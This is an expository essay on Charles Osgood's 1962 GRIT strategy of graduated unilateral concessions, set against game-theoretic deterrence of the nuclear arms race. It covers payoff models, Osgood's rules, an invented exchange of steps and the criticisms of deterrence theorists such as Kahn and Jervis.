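# Graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction (GRIT) as an alternative to game-theoretic deterrence

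## The nuclear arms race and the logic of deterrence

Graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction (GRIT) is a strategy in which one of two armed rivals takes a small conciliatory step without waiting for an agreement, announces it and invites the other to reciprocate. If the rival does, the first side takes a larger step, and the exchange continues until tension has fallen enough for ordinary negotiation.

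The American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed GRIT in 1962 as an alternative to strategies that relied on threats alone in the nuclear rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union. The leading idea in American strategy at the time was deterrence, which meant preventing a hostile act by threatening harm that outweighs the gain. Some of the reasoning behind deterrence drew on game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose.

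### The strategic position around 1960

Between 1955 and 1960, each superpower's stock of nuclear warheads grew roughly eightfold. By 1960 the United States had 18,638, according to figures the Department of Energy declassified in 1993, and the Soviet Union had about 1,600, according to later estimates. The American total peaked at 31,255 in 1967, as Norris (2013) records in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*. Kristensen and Norris (2013) estimate in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* that the two superpowers built about 97 percent of all warheads made since 1945.

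A lead of more than eleven to one did not make Americans feel safe, and in 1960 they were arguing about a supposed "missile gap" in the Soviets' favor. Part of the problem was that most American warheads were meant for bombers, which were vulnerable to surprise attack while parked on airfields. NRDC, an American environmental group, lists 6,954 warheads for long-range bombers in 1960 in its *Table of US Nuclear Warheads*, against 13 on land-based intercontinental missiles and 34 on submarines. Donald Brennan, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, explained in *Daedalus*' special issue *Arms Control* (1960) that an attacker who struck first, as at Pearl Harbor, might destroy so many of the victim's weapons that the retaliation would be bearable. The remedy was a second-strike force, one that could survive a surprise attack and still retaliate. The United States was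 trying to build one with concrete shelters, mobile launchers and Polaris missile submarines, which are hard to find at sea.

None of this protected the population. At the end of the Second World War, no country could do the United States serious harm. By 1960, Brennan wrote, a Soviet attack could kill tens of millions of Americans, and Soviet security had declined just as steeply. He cited a hypothetical attack, prepared by analysts for congressional hearings in 1959, in which 263 bombs with a combined yield of 1,446 megatons would kill 50 million people and seriously injure another 20 million. Jerome Wiesner, a member of the President's Science Advisory Committee, wrote in the same issue that the Soviets had matched every American advance he had seen in fifteen years of defense work. The result was "twin spirals of invention and production" that made both countries progressively less secure.

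A committee of ten nations, five from each bloc, met 48 times in Geneva between March and June 1960 without reaching agreement. The Soviet side wanted a treaty on general and complete disarmament within four years, with every stage settled before anyone began. The Western side wanted to start with limited measures, such as safeguards against surprise attack and an end to the production of bomb material, and to verify each one before going further. Soviet delegates complained that this amounted to control without disarmament. Western delegates replied that the Soviet plan would let inspectors count only the forces a government declared it was eliminating, so hidden forces would escape notice.

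In May Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and a summit meeting in Paris collapsed over the affair. The Soviet bloc walked out of the Geneva talks on 27 June. A contemporary account, *U-2 Incident Wrecks Paris Summit Meeting*, treats the strain over the spy plane as one cause of the breakdown. In the State Department's *Official Report of the U.S. Delegation*, American officials instead accused the Soviets of caring only about propaganda. The chief American delegate, Frederick Eaton (1960), privately agreed in his *Letter From the Chairman of the U.S. Delegation*, but admitted that "we never got down to the stage of concrete and business-like negotiations". He wrote that for Washington the conference had been largely a matter of bargaining with its own allies, above all France. Both documents are American, so they are better evidence of the deadlock than of Soviet motives.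 Under the rival plans, neither side would give anything up until the other had signed something.

### How deterrence works

Deterrence is much older than nuclear weapons. Brennan's essay in *Daedalus* gives the example of a policeman on his beat, whose presence prevents some crimes because it carries a threat of punishment. A country could survive the failure of an ordinary military threat, but a failure of nuclear deterrence might lead to a general war, so strategists began to study closely what makes a threat work.

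Brennan quoted a summary of their findings by Thomas Schelling, an economist who became the best-known theorist of the subject. A threat has to be credible, and it is less credible if carrying it out would badly hurt the side that makes it. That side therefore has to commit itself in a way that makes backing out difficult. The rival also needs some assurance that it will be spared if it complies. A country with too great a capacity for surprise attack may frighten its rival into striking first. On this view, more force is not always better, and deterrence already includes some reassurance, which means convincing a rival that one does not intend to exploit its cooperation.

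During the 1950s the United States threatened nuclear retaliation even against conventional attacks. By 1960, on Brennan's figures, a Soviet reply to such retaliation might have killed 10 to 70 million Americans. Secretary of State Christian Herter had told the Senate that he could not imagine a president starting an all-out nuclear war unless the country itself faced devastation. Brennan concluded that the threat was barely credible and that the United States should prepare to meet conventional attacks with conventional forces.

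Game theorists model this kind of contest as Chicken, named after the dare in which two drivers race toward each other and the one who swerves loses. If neither swerves, both suffer their worst outcome. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) describes deterrence as a contest of this kind, in which each side tries to convince the other that it will stand firm, so that the other can avoid disaster only by backing down. A voluntary concession is risky in such a contest because the rival may take it as a sign that the side making it is starting to back down.

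Much of the thinking about deterrence was nevertheless informal. Schelling uses no equations in his summary and argues from examples of trapped lions, madmen and small children. Game theory gave strategists a vocabulary and a habit of asking how the other side would reply, but it only occasionally gave them a result they could not have reached without mathematics.

### The arms race as a prisoner's dilemma

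Chicken fits a crisis in which both sides already have their weapons. The standard model of the decision to build them is the prisoner's dilemma. Each government does better by arming (defecting) whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual restraint (cooperation) to mutual arming. Each chooses once, without knowing the other's choice. Each cell lists the American payoff first and the Soviet payoff second, and higher numbers are better.

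| | Soviet Union: restraint | Soviet Union: arming |
|---|---|---|
| **United States: restraint** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **United States: arming** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each side would most like to arm while the other holds back (a payoff of 5), followed by mutual restraint (3), an arms race (1), and holding back alone (0). The numbers are a convention. Only their order matters when the game is played once, and Jervis gives only the order.

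If the Soviets hold back, the United States gets 3 from restraint and 5 from arming. If the Soviets arm, it gets 0 from restraint and 1 from arming. Arming is the better choice for the United States in both cases, and because the table is symmetrical, it is also the better choice for the Soviets. Both sides therefore arm, and each gets 1.

Mutual arming is an equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by changing its own choice alone. A side that switched to restraint would fall from 1 to 0. The other outcomes are not equilibria. From mutual restraint, either side can rise from 3 to 5 by arming. If only one side arms, the other can rise from 0 to 1 by arming too. The only equilibrium therefore leaves both governments with 1, when mutual restraint would give each of them 3.

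More trust would not make restraint the better choice. Suppose Washington puts the probability of Soviet restraint at *p*. Restraint is then worth 3*p* on average, while arming is worth 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*. Arming is therefore worth 1 + *p* more, a gap that is positive for every value of *p* and widest when Washington is certain that the Soviets will hold back.

Going first does not help either. If Washington disarms in plain view, Moscow can then get 3 by disarming or 5 by arming, so it arms. If Washington arms, Moscow can get 0 by disarming or 1 by arming, so it still arms. Washington can foresee both replies, so it is choosing between 0 for conceding and 1 for arming. Under these assumptions, conceding first is a mistake because the game ends once Moscow has moved, leaving no later round in which to reward a good answer or punish a bad one.

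Few strategists treated the arms race as a one-shot game. Governments set military budgets every year and take years to build a weapon, so each side can learn much about what the other has done before it chooses again. Jervis points out that defecting is no longer the only rational response once the game repeats indefinitely, so strategies such as tit for tat (cooperate first, then copy the other player's last move) can also be rational. Schelling had already written about breaking one large bargain into a series of small ones, so that neither side loses much if the other cheats. His essay in the *Daedalus* issue is titled "Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization".

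The table therefore poorly represents what deterrence theorists believed, but it does capture one thing they took seriously, the zero payoff for being the only side to hold back. Jervis thinks that fear of this outcome drives states apart more than any other part of the table. He adds that the fear eases when a state could survive a surprise attack, because it can then wait to see what its rival does. This gives second-strike forces an odd place in the argument over GRIT, because they are the main instrument of deterrence but also make a small concession survivable.

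### The security dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, each side would exploit the other if it could, but states with no such wish can still end up in an arms race. Jervis attributes this to the security dilemma, in which many of the things a state does for its own safety make other states less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbors, but governments rarely have such harmless measures. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and the British thought of that navy as defensive. But a fleet of that size could also cut off German trade and seize German colonies, so the Germans saw it as a standing threat. When Germany built a powerful fleet of its own, Britain saw it as an offensive weapon. Jervis writes that the German navy really was an instrument against Britain, so he does not attribute the rivalry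 entirely to misunderstanding.

Jervis uses the Stag Hunt, a game he takes from Rousseau, to model states that would prefer peace. Hunters can trap a stag if they all stay at their posts, but any of them may desert to chase a rabbit. In the table above, this swaps the top two payoffs, so mutual restraint is worth 5 and arming alone is worth 3. Restraint then brings 5*p* on average and arming brings 1 + 2*p*, so restraint is the better choice whenever *p* is greater than one third. Each side's best choice now depends on how much it trusts the other, so a concession that raises the rival's confidence could change what the rival does. Mutual arming remains an equilibrium too, because a side that held back alone would fall from 1 to 0. An observer who sees two governments arming therefore cannot tell from this alone which game they are in.

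Governments make the dilemma worse when they fail to notice it. Jervis quotes Secretary of State Dean Acheson, who told senators in 1949 that the treaty founding NATO threatened only aggressors, and that any nation that felt threatened should remember the biblical line about the guilty who flee when nobody pursues them. By that reasoning, a Soviet objection to the treaty proved Soviet aggressiveness. The opposite error can do more harm. British leaders in the 1930s, anxious not to repeat 1914, treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances, and Jervis holds that their policy "helped destroy Europe".

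### What the parties dispute

Osgood and his critics disagreed about what drove the rivalry. Osgood's view was close to what political scientists call the spiral model, in which conflict comes mainly from mutual fear and misreading, and threats make it worse. In October 1961 he told a student disarmament group at Harvard that every move in the Cold War drew a matching military reaction, according to the *Harvard Crimson* report *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961). This gave him hope that the two governments might also respond to each other's reductions, though that hope was misplaced if the cause of the rivalry was Soviet ambition.

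Norris attributes the American build-up partly to competition among the armed services, which gives reason to doubt that the arms race was only an exchange between the two governments. An Army general told Congress in the 1950s that the Army alone needed 151,000 nuclear weapons, and the head of the Air Force's bomber command wanted 10,000 Minuteman missiles. A friendly Soviet gesture would not have ended such demands. However, Norris also describes how each time the Soviets caught up, they spurred the next American program, which is the pattern Osgood had in mind.

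A related dispute is whether a rival will reciprocate concessions at all. A frightened government might welcome a concession or suspect a trick, and an ambitious one might accept it and give nothing back. American experts were already divided before Osgood's book appeared. In *Daedalus*, Brennan conceded that supporters of partial, graduated unilateral disarmament could "make a strong case" that other countries would follow without any loss of security to the United States. In the same issue, Wiesner doubted that the Western allies could safely halt the arms race by acting alone.

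The historical record is also disputed, because friendly moves by the two sides may both have another cause. In June 1963 President Kennedy announced a halt to American nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Conciliatory Soviet moves followed, and by August the two governments had signed a treaty banning all but underground tests. Supporters of GRIT count this as their best case, while critics ask whether the governments would have signed the treaty anyway.

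## Osgood's case for making the first concession

Before writing about the arms race, Osgood, a professor of psychology and communications at the University of Illinois, had made his name by measuring the feelings that words evoke, such as how good or how strong a thing seems to people who hear its name. His early article on the Cold War, *Suggestions for winning the real war with communism* (1959), appeared in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. He used the strategy's full name as the title of a report he wrote at Illinois, *Graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction* (1960), and published his book *An Alternative to War or Surrender* in 1962.

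In *Psycho-Social Dynamics and the Prospects for Mankind* (1983), a late restatement of the strategy, Osgood recalled noticing the initials GRIT while doodling at a conference. He generally disliked acronyms, but he thought this one suggested the determination and patience the strategy would demand. He kept revising the rules and had ten by 1980. The nonproliferation researcher Sarah Bidgood notes that this list put much more emphasis on protecting the side that concedes first in case the other defects. The ten rules in his 1983 essay are therefore probably more cautious than the strategy Americans first debated.

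### How enemies see each other

Osgood called people's preference for ideas that match in feeling "psycho-logic". In laboratory comparisons, people produced sentences joining matching qualities, such as "Tom is tall and strong", faster than sentences joining clashing ones, such as "Tom is tall but weak". Osgood thought people simplified international affairs in the same way. If our side is kind and fair, we assume the other side must be cruel and unfair. We find it acceptable to send troops to a friendly country on an enemy's border, but are outraged when the enemy does the same. He recalled that in the 1960s many Americans found it hard to believe that Russia and China had become enemies, because they expected two villains to be on the same side, and that some suspected a Communist trick.

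Because both sides think this way, each sees a mirror image of what the other sees. Osgood argued in a 1961 talk at Harvard that every belligerent step reinforces the "bogeyman image" in both camps, the *Crimson* reported in *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'*. Outside psychology, The Nation's *The Balance of Blame* (1960) similarly attributed the danger of a third world war to the "fearful symmetry" of the cold warriors, in which an act by one side aggravates the other, whose reaction aggravates the first.

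Psycho-logic suggests why friendly gestures so often fail. The belief that the Soviets are hostile conflicts with the news that they have made a concession, and the easiest way to resolve the conflict is to decide that the concession is a trick. The rival then still sees its enemy as hostile, and may even see it as more hostile than before. Most of Osgood's rules make sense as attempts to keep the rival from dismissing a concession in this way.

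He also argued that people think more rigidly under stress. As anxiety rises beyond some optimum level, their strongest habits become stronger and their weaker ones weaker, so they are least likely to find a new solution when they most need one. He cited studies in which groups making decisions under stress considered fewer alternatives, tested their ideas less against reality and made poorer moral judgments. If Osgood was right, a threat makes it harder for a rival to weigh the consequences calmly, as the side making the threat wants it to do. A simple theory of deterrence leaves out this effect. Osgood's mention of an optimum means that he did not think all tension was harmful.

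Osgood thought that fear of war would not correct these habits on its own. People find pleasant thoughts easier to process than unpleasant ones, a tendency he called "Pollyannaism". They also respond more to immediate, concrete rewards and punishments than to remote, symbolic ones, so the money from an arms contract can influence them more than the abstract possibility of nuclear war. In 1983, Osgood followed this reasoning to the conclusion that a major nuclear accident with full television coverage would be one of the most useful things that could happen. He conceded that many thousands might die, but thought the shock might lead to decisions that saved millions.

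The evidence for this psychology is uneven. A delay in producing the word "but" in a laboratory is weak evidence that a foreign ministry will misread a diplomatic cable, because its officials have time, files and colleagues who disagree. Osgood's best political example was small. Early in 1961 the Soviets released the captured crew of an RB-47, an American reconnaissance plane, and President Kennedy repeated that U-2 flights over the Soviet Union had stopped. Osgood told his Harvard audience that the "editorial images" of both countries changed markedly afterward. This shows that hostile images can soften after an exchange of gestures, but newspapers may soften their tone without any change in military planning.

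Critics also questioned the idea that the two sides mirrored each other. In his chapter of *The Liberal Papers*, a 1962 collection on foreign policy, Osgood complained that Americans had turned a complex world into black and white. Time's *Throwing the Book* replied that the collection's contributors saw the two sides as similar shades of gray, which was "an 'oversimplified world'" too. The reply has some force, because two governments can hold equally distorted pictures of each other while one of them is in fact more aggressive, and a study of how people form enemy images cannot establish which one.

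### Changing the rival's expectations

To find an equilibrium, a theorist usually takes each side's preferences and expectations as given and works out its best reply. In the Stag Hunt, with the payoffs used earlier, restraint is the better choice for a side only if it thinks the chance that its rival will also show restraint is above one third. If Moscow has these preferences but puts the chance at only 20 percent, it arms. If Washington has the same preferences and doubts, it arms too. Both governments have reasoned correctly, and each now sees the other's arming as evidence that its suspicion was justified.

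Osgood wanted to raise the 20 percent. If American conduct persuaded Moscow that the chance was 40 percent, restraint would become Moscow's best reply, even with its preferences unchanged. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, no gain in trust would do this. Osgood's argument therefore holds only if the rival would prefer mutual restraint when it felt safe, or if the contest lasts long enough for good conduct to be rewarded later.

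Osgood thought the arms race showed that governments could coordinate without a treaty. In what he called calculated escalation, one side acts on its own initiative, the other feels compelled to answer, and the steps grow until one side wins or both countries are destroyed. GRIT keeps this pattern, but each step is meant to lower tension. In extracts from his 1962 book printed in the Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), Osgood called this "an arms race in reverse". The comparison is incomplete because a government protects itself when it answers a new missile with another, but gives something up when it answers a reduction. Its habit of responding to threats therefore does not show that it will respond to concessions.

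Osgood also argued, in *An Analysis of the Cold War Mentality* (1961), that if one side kept up carefully graduated steps for long enough, public opinion inside and outside the rival country would force its government to respond. Outside pressure is plausible, since both superpowers were courting the same neutral governments, but domestic pressure is less plausible in the Soviet Union, where the government controlled the press and faced no contested elections. Because a government with a free press would feel domestic pressure more, Moscow could find it easier to push Washington into concessions than the reverse.

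### The rules and the reasons for them

Both superpowers had made friendly gestures during the late 1950s, but little came of them. In his 1961 article, Osgood blamed the way the two governments had made them. The gestures were not part of a consistent, gradually expanding policy. Neither government announced them in advance or said what kind of response it hoped for, and both used them as ammunition in the Cold War. GRIT's rules are largely meant to correct these failures and to protect the side that goes first.

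The most important protection is that no initiative may reduce a country's ability to inflict unacceptable nuclear retaliation. Osgood regarded nuclear forces as both a deterrent and a "security base" from which a government could take limited risks. He attached two conditions: the government must make clear that it intends the force only for retaliation, and it should keep no more than deterrence requires. He therefore accepted the second-strike force at the center of deterrence theory. He disagreed about what to do with forces above that minimum, which in the American case were probably large.

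The same caution applies to conventional forces. A country must still be able to meet a conventional attack with a conventional response of suitable size. Both sides can reduce their forces, but they should stay roughly equal wherever those forces face each other. Osgood advised starting in the regions with the least tension and moving gradually toward the most dangerous ones, which would put a place like Berlin near the end.

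The size of each step depends on how the rival responded to earlier ones. The next step can be larger if the rival makes a genuine reply of suitable weight; otherwise, it carries about the same risk as the last. Osgood called this self-regulating, and it was his main reply to the charge of recklessness. He argued that escalation and staying frozen at a high level of tension were dangerous too, while with GRIT "the risk comes in small packages".

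Osgood also wanted steps to vary in kind and place. A country that kept cutting its submarine fleet, or kept withdrawing from Europe, would eventually weaken itself in that one area. Repeated moves in the same field can also feel like pressure to the rival, because they narrow its possible responses. The 1962 book lists cultural, scientific, economic, political and legal initiatives alongside disarmament. It also includes a rule that the rival should not be able to predict the field, place or timing of a step before it is announced, presumably so that the rival cannot discount the gesture or prepare a hostile interpretation. That rule is not among the ten rules of 1983.

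To get a response, a government has to convince its rival that it sincerely wants to reduce tension. Osgood thought this ruled out mixing threats with conciliation. He argued that threats provoke aggressive impulses and promises provoke friendly ones, and that because these impulses are incompatible, each policy destroys the credibility of the other. He wanted leaders to signal a complete change of policy at the outset and then control every department as tightly as they would in a war, so that an uncoordinated military exercise did not contradict the message.

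Osgood seems to have thought that a government may keep the means of retaliation but should not brandish them while it conciliates a rival. Schelling treated threats and assurances as parts of a single policy, so Osgood's position breaks with deterrence theory more sharply than his acceptance of a retaliatory force might suggest. It is doubtful that a rival would notice the difference between possessing the weapons and brandishing them, since the missiles that make retaliation certain also frighten the people they are aimed at.

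Osgood wanted each step announced publicly, some time before it happened, as part of a deliberate policy. An unexpected withdrawal could alarm everyone involved. If it were large, the rival might also conclude that the other side had lost confidence in its own strength, and the rival might then become more aggressive. An announcement explains the step before the rival can interpret it with suspicion. Some gestures, however, depend on secrecy. Burgess and Burgess, who describe GRIT as a way to link de-escalating gestures, point out that white South African leaders met members of the outlawed African National Congress abroad before Nelson Mandela's release in 1990. Publicity could have made those meetings impossible.

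The announcement should invite an answer without demanding a particular one. In 1961 Osgood complained that governments had failed to spell out possible forms of reciprocation. By 1983 his emphasis had shifted, and he warned that specifying the exact form and size turns the invitation into a demand, with an implied threat if the rival refuses. The two positions are compatible if a government offers examples and leaves the choice open. Osgood wanted it left open because he thought people are most affected by their own conciliatory acts. A leader who has freely chosen to make a concession has to explain it to himself and his colleagues, and he cannot say that the other side forced him.

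A government must carry out each announced step on schedule, even if the rival has promised nothing. Waiting for a promise would make the step an ordinary bargain, and canceling it would confirm that the announcement was propaganda. The government should then take further steps for a considerable period, again without requiring an answer. Osgood compared this to the steady pounding of a nail, and admitted that it was the feature most likely to anger military men. In the 1962 version, he added that the initiatives should continue even if events elsewhere raise tension.

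Finally, each step should be as clear and easy to check as possible. At Harvard, Osgood said that words will be misunderstood until deeds clarify them, but he knew that rivals can misread deeds too. Early steps carry little risk, so a government can choose ones whose meaning is obvious. Osgood hoped that these steps would gradually reduce the resistance to inspection. The dispute over inspection at Geneva in 1960 had stopped the process before it began, and he proposed building confidence first and introducing the more intrusive forms of verification later.

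The 1983 list has no separate rule about firmness against encroachment, though later summaries sometimes treat it as one. The requirement to keep a graded conventional response serves much the same purpose, because it lets a government resist an attack on an ally or a blockade of a city without threatening nuclear war. The government can keep making concessions elsewhere as long as its resistance stays local and proportionate.

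### Three rounds of an imaginary exchange

Suppose Washington had tried the strategy in 1962. The sequence is invented, but Osgood suggested two of its steps, a two-way warning system and the withdrawal of foreign bases, in his Harvard talk.

In January the president announces a new policy of reducing tension. Beginning on 1 March, he says, an Arctic radar station will send Moscow the same warnings it sends to American commanders. The Soviets would then see American bombers coming as early as Americans would see Soviet ones, which is evidence that Washington does not plan to strike first. The president invites Moscow to respond however it considers appropriate. On 1 March the station begins transmitting. The risk is slight, and American missiles and submarines can still retaliate.

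In April, Moscow stops jamming Western radio broadcasts. Though unrelated to radar, this is a visible concession of roughly the same weight, so Washington takes a larger step. It announces that in September it will close a bomber base in North Africa, well away from the main confrontation in Germany. When the base closes on time, Moscow withdraws an army division from Hungary and lets foreign journalists watch it leave. For the third round, Washington announces that it will stop producing plutonium for weapons for one year and open its reactors to foreign inspectors. It chooses this step because the halt is easy to check and existing warheads are enough for retaliation. If Moscow halts its own production, the two governments can turn the matching halts into a treaty, in a better atmosphere than the one at Geneva.

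Suppose that Moscow says nothing after the radar station opens. Washington keeps the station running but makes no change at the North African base. In May it announces a small step in another field, such as lifting travel restrictions on Soviet scientists, and in the autumn it makes it easier for Soviet agencies to buy American grain. It repeats the invitation with each announcement. By the end of the year Washington has made three concessions despite Moscow's silence, keeping them about equal in size so as not to reward that silence.

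Exploitation is harder to handle. Moscow might answer the first step in kind and then, after Washington closes the North African base, begin moving forces into a neighboring country. Under the rule on conventional defense, Washington would send enough troops to stop the advance and say publicly that they will leave when the Soviet forces do. It would make no nuclear threat and would not retaliate in another region. If it had already announced the plutonium halt, it would carry it out on schedule, since breaking the promise would damage the credibility of every later one. If it had not, the natural course would be to return to a step the size of the radar station, far from the dispute.

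Osgood's rules do not quite settle this last choice. They make larger concessions depend on reciprocation and call for steps of similar size when the rival stays silent, but they do not distinguish a rival that ignores a concession from one that uses it to attack. Sending troops is also hard to reconcile with his warning against mixed signals. Washington would regard the deployment as limited and defensive, but Moscow might see it as proof that the conciliatory policy had been a pose, as Osgood's account of how enemies think would predict.

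### Disarmament, appeasement and arms control

In the early 1960s Americans used "unilateral" for proposals that had little in common. Horowitz tried to separate them in his 1965 essay *Unilateral Initiatives*. He describes unilateral disarmament as the rapid and total dismantling of a country's armed forces, or at least of its thermonuclear arsenal, whatever the opponent does. Its supporters expect the opponent to follow. They admit the military risk but think continuing the arms race is riskier, and they believe old fears and antagonisms have made disarmament by agreement impossible.

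A strategy of unilateral initiatives is much less sweeping. Horowitz lists five components:

- The government presents its plans clearly to the enemy, to reduce the enemy's fear.
- It does not raise military spending on the assumption that the enemy is about to attack.
- It keeps each initiative small enough for reciprocation to remain possible.
- It announces each one in advance, and publicizes it in the enemy's own country if it can.
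- It does not demand an answer, either before or after the step.

Most of this is close to Osgood, but Horowitz's definition allows a country to weaken its own military position, while Osgood's rules protect the ability to retaliate and to meet a conventional attack. The limit on military spending also has no direct counterpart among the ten rules. A country with weak conventional forces might have to spend more on them before it could safely begin.

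Writers used the labels loosely. Horowitz placed the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm among the writers on initiatives, although Fromm's essay in Daedalus was titled "The Case for Unilateral Disarmament". A 1960 working paper, part of which The Harvard Crimson printed as *Unilateral Steps Toward Disarmament*, called for "independent American initiatives", including the destruction of thermonuclear weapons. It started from a rejection of deterrence, whereas under Osgood's rules a government could destroy only those thermonuclear weapons it did not need for retaliation. A reader who knew only the word "initiatives" could easily have confused the two proposals.

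Politicians had little interest in such distinctions. Time reported that when *The Liberal Papers* appeared, the Senate's Republican leader, Everett Dirksen, proposed renaming it "Our American Munich", after the 1938 agreement that gave Hitler part of Czechoslovakia. The Republican national chairman called the book a "surrender plan". Democratic congressmen whom the party linked to it hurried to deny involvement. Dirksen mainly attacked proposals to bring Communist China into the United Nations, hold a vote on the future of Formosa (Taiwan), demilitarize West Germany and shrink NATO. These were large political changes, and demilitarizing West Germany would have broken Osgood's rules about keeping forces equal in regions of confrontation and leaving the tensest places until late.

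The charge that GRIT is appeasement deserves an answer. An appeaser gives a rival what it demands in the hope of satisfying it, which teaches the rival that demands work. Under GRIT, the side making the concession chooses what to give and when, and the rival can obtain larger concessions only by making some of its own. This distinction is clear when the rival reciprocates but less clear when it does not, because a rival that never intends to reciprocate still receives small concessions until the other side loses patience. Osgood guards against this by keeping the concessions small and leaving the conceding side's retaliatory force intact.

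GRIT also differs from negotiated arms control, in which neither side has to move until both have agreed on terms. In the 1962 book Osgood described his strategy as "more like courtship than marriage, more like a conversation than a prayer". Each side watches the other, sometimes leading and sometimes following. He did not reject treaties, and he hoped that a series of initiatives would give negotiators the momentum they lacked. But he came to distrust arms control as a goal. In 1983 he wrote that SALT I and SALT II, the 1970s agreements that set limits on long-range weapons, had allowed both sides to increase their nuclear capabilities.

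Horowitz describes another policy that could be confused with GRIT, a unilateral system of arms limitation. A country sets its own ceiling on forces and weapons, discloses as much as it can about them, and publishes a timetable for reaching the ceiling. It often also states publicly what it will do if another country takes advantage. Osgood's rules include no such published penalty, presumably because it would sound like a threat. Leaving it out keeps the tone of an initiative friendly, but a hostile rival must then guess how far it can go.

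Like GRIT, tit for tat opens with a friendly move and relies on reciprocity. But it does not keep making conciliatory moves when the other side fails to respond, so two sides already copying each other's hostile moves can continue indefinitely. Bartos and Wehr compare this to a Sicilian vendetta, which can end only if someone takes a first step toward reconciliation. They recommend adding an occasional unilateral de-escalation, whereas Osgood wanted a planned series of such steps.

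### How long to wait, and what counts as an answer

Osgood asked governments to persist for "a considerable period" but gave no number. The rule of keeping unanswered steps the same size limits the risk of each step but not the total risk, which grows as the steps add up. Suppose a country has 100 more missiles than it needs for secure retaliation, and each initiative gives up 5 of them. If the rival never reciprocates, the country can make 20 concessions before it reaches the minimum. With steps of 20 missiles, it can make only 5. Smaller steps let the country continue for longer, but a suspicious rival can dismiss them more easily. The limit is not always this strict, because nonmilitary steps reduce security less and a country can reverse some measures, such as a production halt.

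Silence is also difficult to interpret. A frightened government might need months to decide whether an offer is sincere, overcome opposition from its generals or consult its allies. An ambitious government might collect concessions and wait for more. Both would behave in much the same way during the first few rounds. Osgood's answer was to keep making concessions long enough for the frightened government to respond, but this also gives the ambitious one more time. Since he did not say what evidence should make a government give up, a supporter can always explain a failure by saying that the government stopped too soon.

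Domestic politics would probably limit the strategy before military security did. A president following the rules would have to announce new concessions while the rival ignored the old ones, and opponents would ask what the country had received in return. Congressmen disowned *The Liberal Papers* before any government had adopted its proposals. Osgood, impatient with official doubts, told the Harvard students that Washington spent far less on thinking up initiatives than on paying "experts" to predict their failure. But his strategy depends on years of patience, so political support for it would have to last through elections.

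It is equally unclear who decides whether a reply is good enough. Osgood wanted any form of reciprocation to count if it was also intended to reduce tension, but he allowed larger steps only after genuine replies of "appropriate magnitude". No outside judge measures intention or magnitude, so the government that made the offer has to compare a radar station with an end to radio jamming, and a base in North Africa with a division in Hungary. If, as Osgood described, people naturally see their own acts as generous and their enemy's as tricks, Washington and Moscow will tend to undervalue each other's offers and replies.

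Suppose each side values the other's concessions at half of what they seem worth to the side making them, and gives back only as much as it thinks it has received. Washington makes a concession it values at 8. Moscow sees a 4 and returns a 4, which Washington sees as a 2. Washington's next step is then a 2, Moscow's reply is a 1, and the exchange dies out even though both governments have been fair by their own standards. Osgood's rule against reducing the steps would stop this decline, since Washington would offer another 8. But for the process to grow, Washington would have to accept a reply that looked like a 2 as enough to justify a larger step. Under Osgood's rules, Washington should expect a reply of suitable weight, but the tendency to undervalue the other side's concessions suggests that it should judge that reply generously.

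Bidgood cites a further difficulty that the political scientist Nicholas Wheeler raised in 2018. GRIT has no mechanism of its own to ensure that a rival that has proved trustworthy on small matters will remain so when the stakes are higher. If Washington's steps carry risks of 1, 2 and 4, a rival that cheats in the first round gains about 1, while a rival that reciprocates twice and cheats in the third gains about 4. Washington would therefore see two honest replies both from a government that wanted peace and from one that was waiting for a concession worth exploiting.

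## The deterrence theorists' case against it

Strategists could prefer threats without believing that Soviet leaders were reckless. Herman Kahn was a physicist turned strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force. Writing in *Daedalus*, he called the arms race "dangerous, but not pointless". He thought cutting forces could be dangerous too, because it might invite a surprise attack like Pearl Harbor or lead to a capitulation like Munich.

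Kahn and his RAND colleague Albert Wohlstetter wrote about the arms race in general, before Osgood's 1962 book appeared. Applied to GRIT, their argument is roughly that the Soviet Union may want gains as well as safety. If it does, it will accept a concession and give nothing in return, and it may conclude that the United States has become less willing to fight. Allies who depend on American protection may conclude the same. If the policy fails, the United States may be unable to recover in time what it gave up.

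### A cautious rival that wants more

Kahn classed both superpowers as status quo powers, but in the Soviet case partly because Moscow "expects to get so much more without running any excessive risks". He described Stalin as willing to take small risks but not large ones, filling power vacuums and pressing relentlessly without being too aggressive. Such a government would not respond to a concession by attacking. If Washington closed a base in North Africa, Moscow might praise the decision and then offer the host country arms. The offer would carry little risk, and Washington could not easily call it a breach of anything.

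Osgood could reply that his rules keep the loss to such a rival small. Erich Fromm argued in the same issue of *Daedalus* that the Soviets had little to gain from conquest. He thought a 2 or 3 percent rise in their own production would be worth more to them, and that occupying Western Europe would mean turning tanks on workers, which might set off revolts in the satellite states. He conceded that Moscow might try to expand in Asia and Africa, but doubted that Washington would start a nuclear war to prevent it even under the existing policy.

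Fromm was defending complete unilateral disarmament at this point, so if he was right, Osgood's much smaller concessions were safe. But his argument explains only why Moscow would not want to occupy the West, not why it would reciprocate concessions it could get without giving anything in return. A correct reading of Soviet aims in 1962 would not have settled the matter for long either. As Jervis points out, a state that accepts the status quo today may become dissatisfied later, and its leaders cannot bind their successors.

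### Resolve and the confidence of allies

Kahn thought that most international bargains, unlike a game of Chicken, leave something for both sides, and that a main purpose of diplomacy was to prevent crises that can end only in one side's humiliation. But such crises may still happen, and he warned that a country less willing to face one may be more likely to end up in one. On this view, a country that concedes loses more than the base or missiles it gives up, because the concession also changes what its rival expects in the next crisis. The problem is worse for a superpower because, as Jervis notes, a retreat that would seem normal from a small state can look like weakness from a large one and invite predation.

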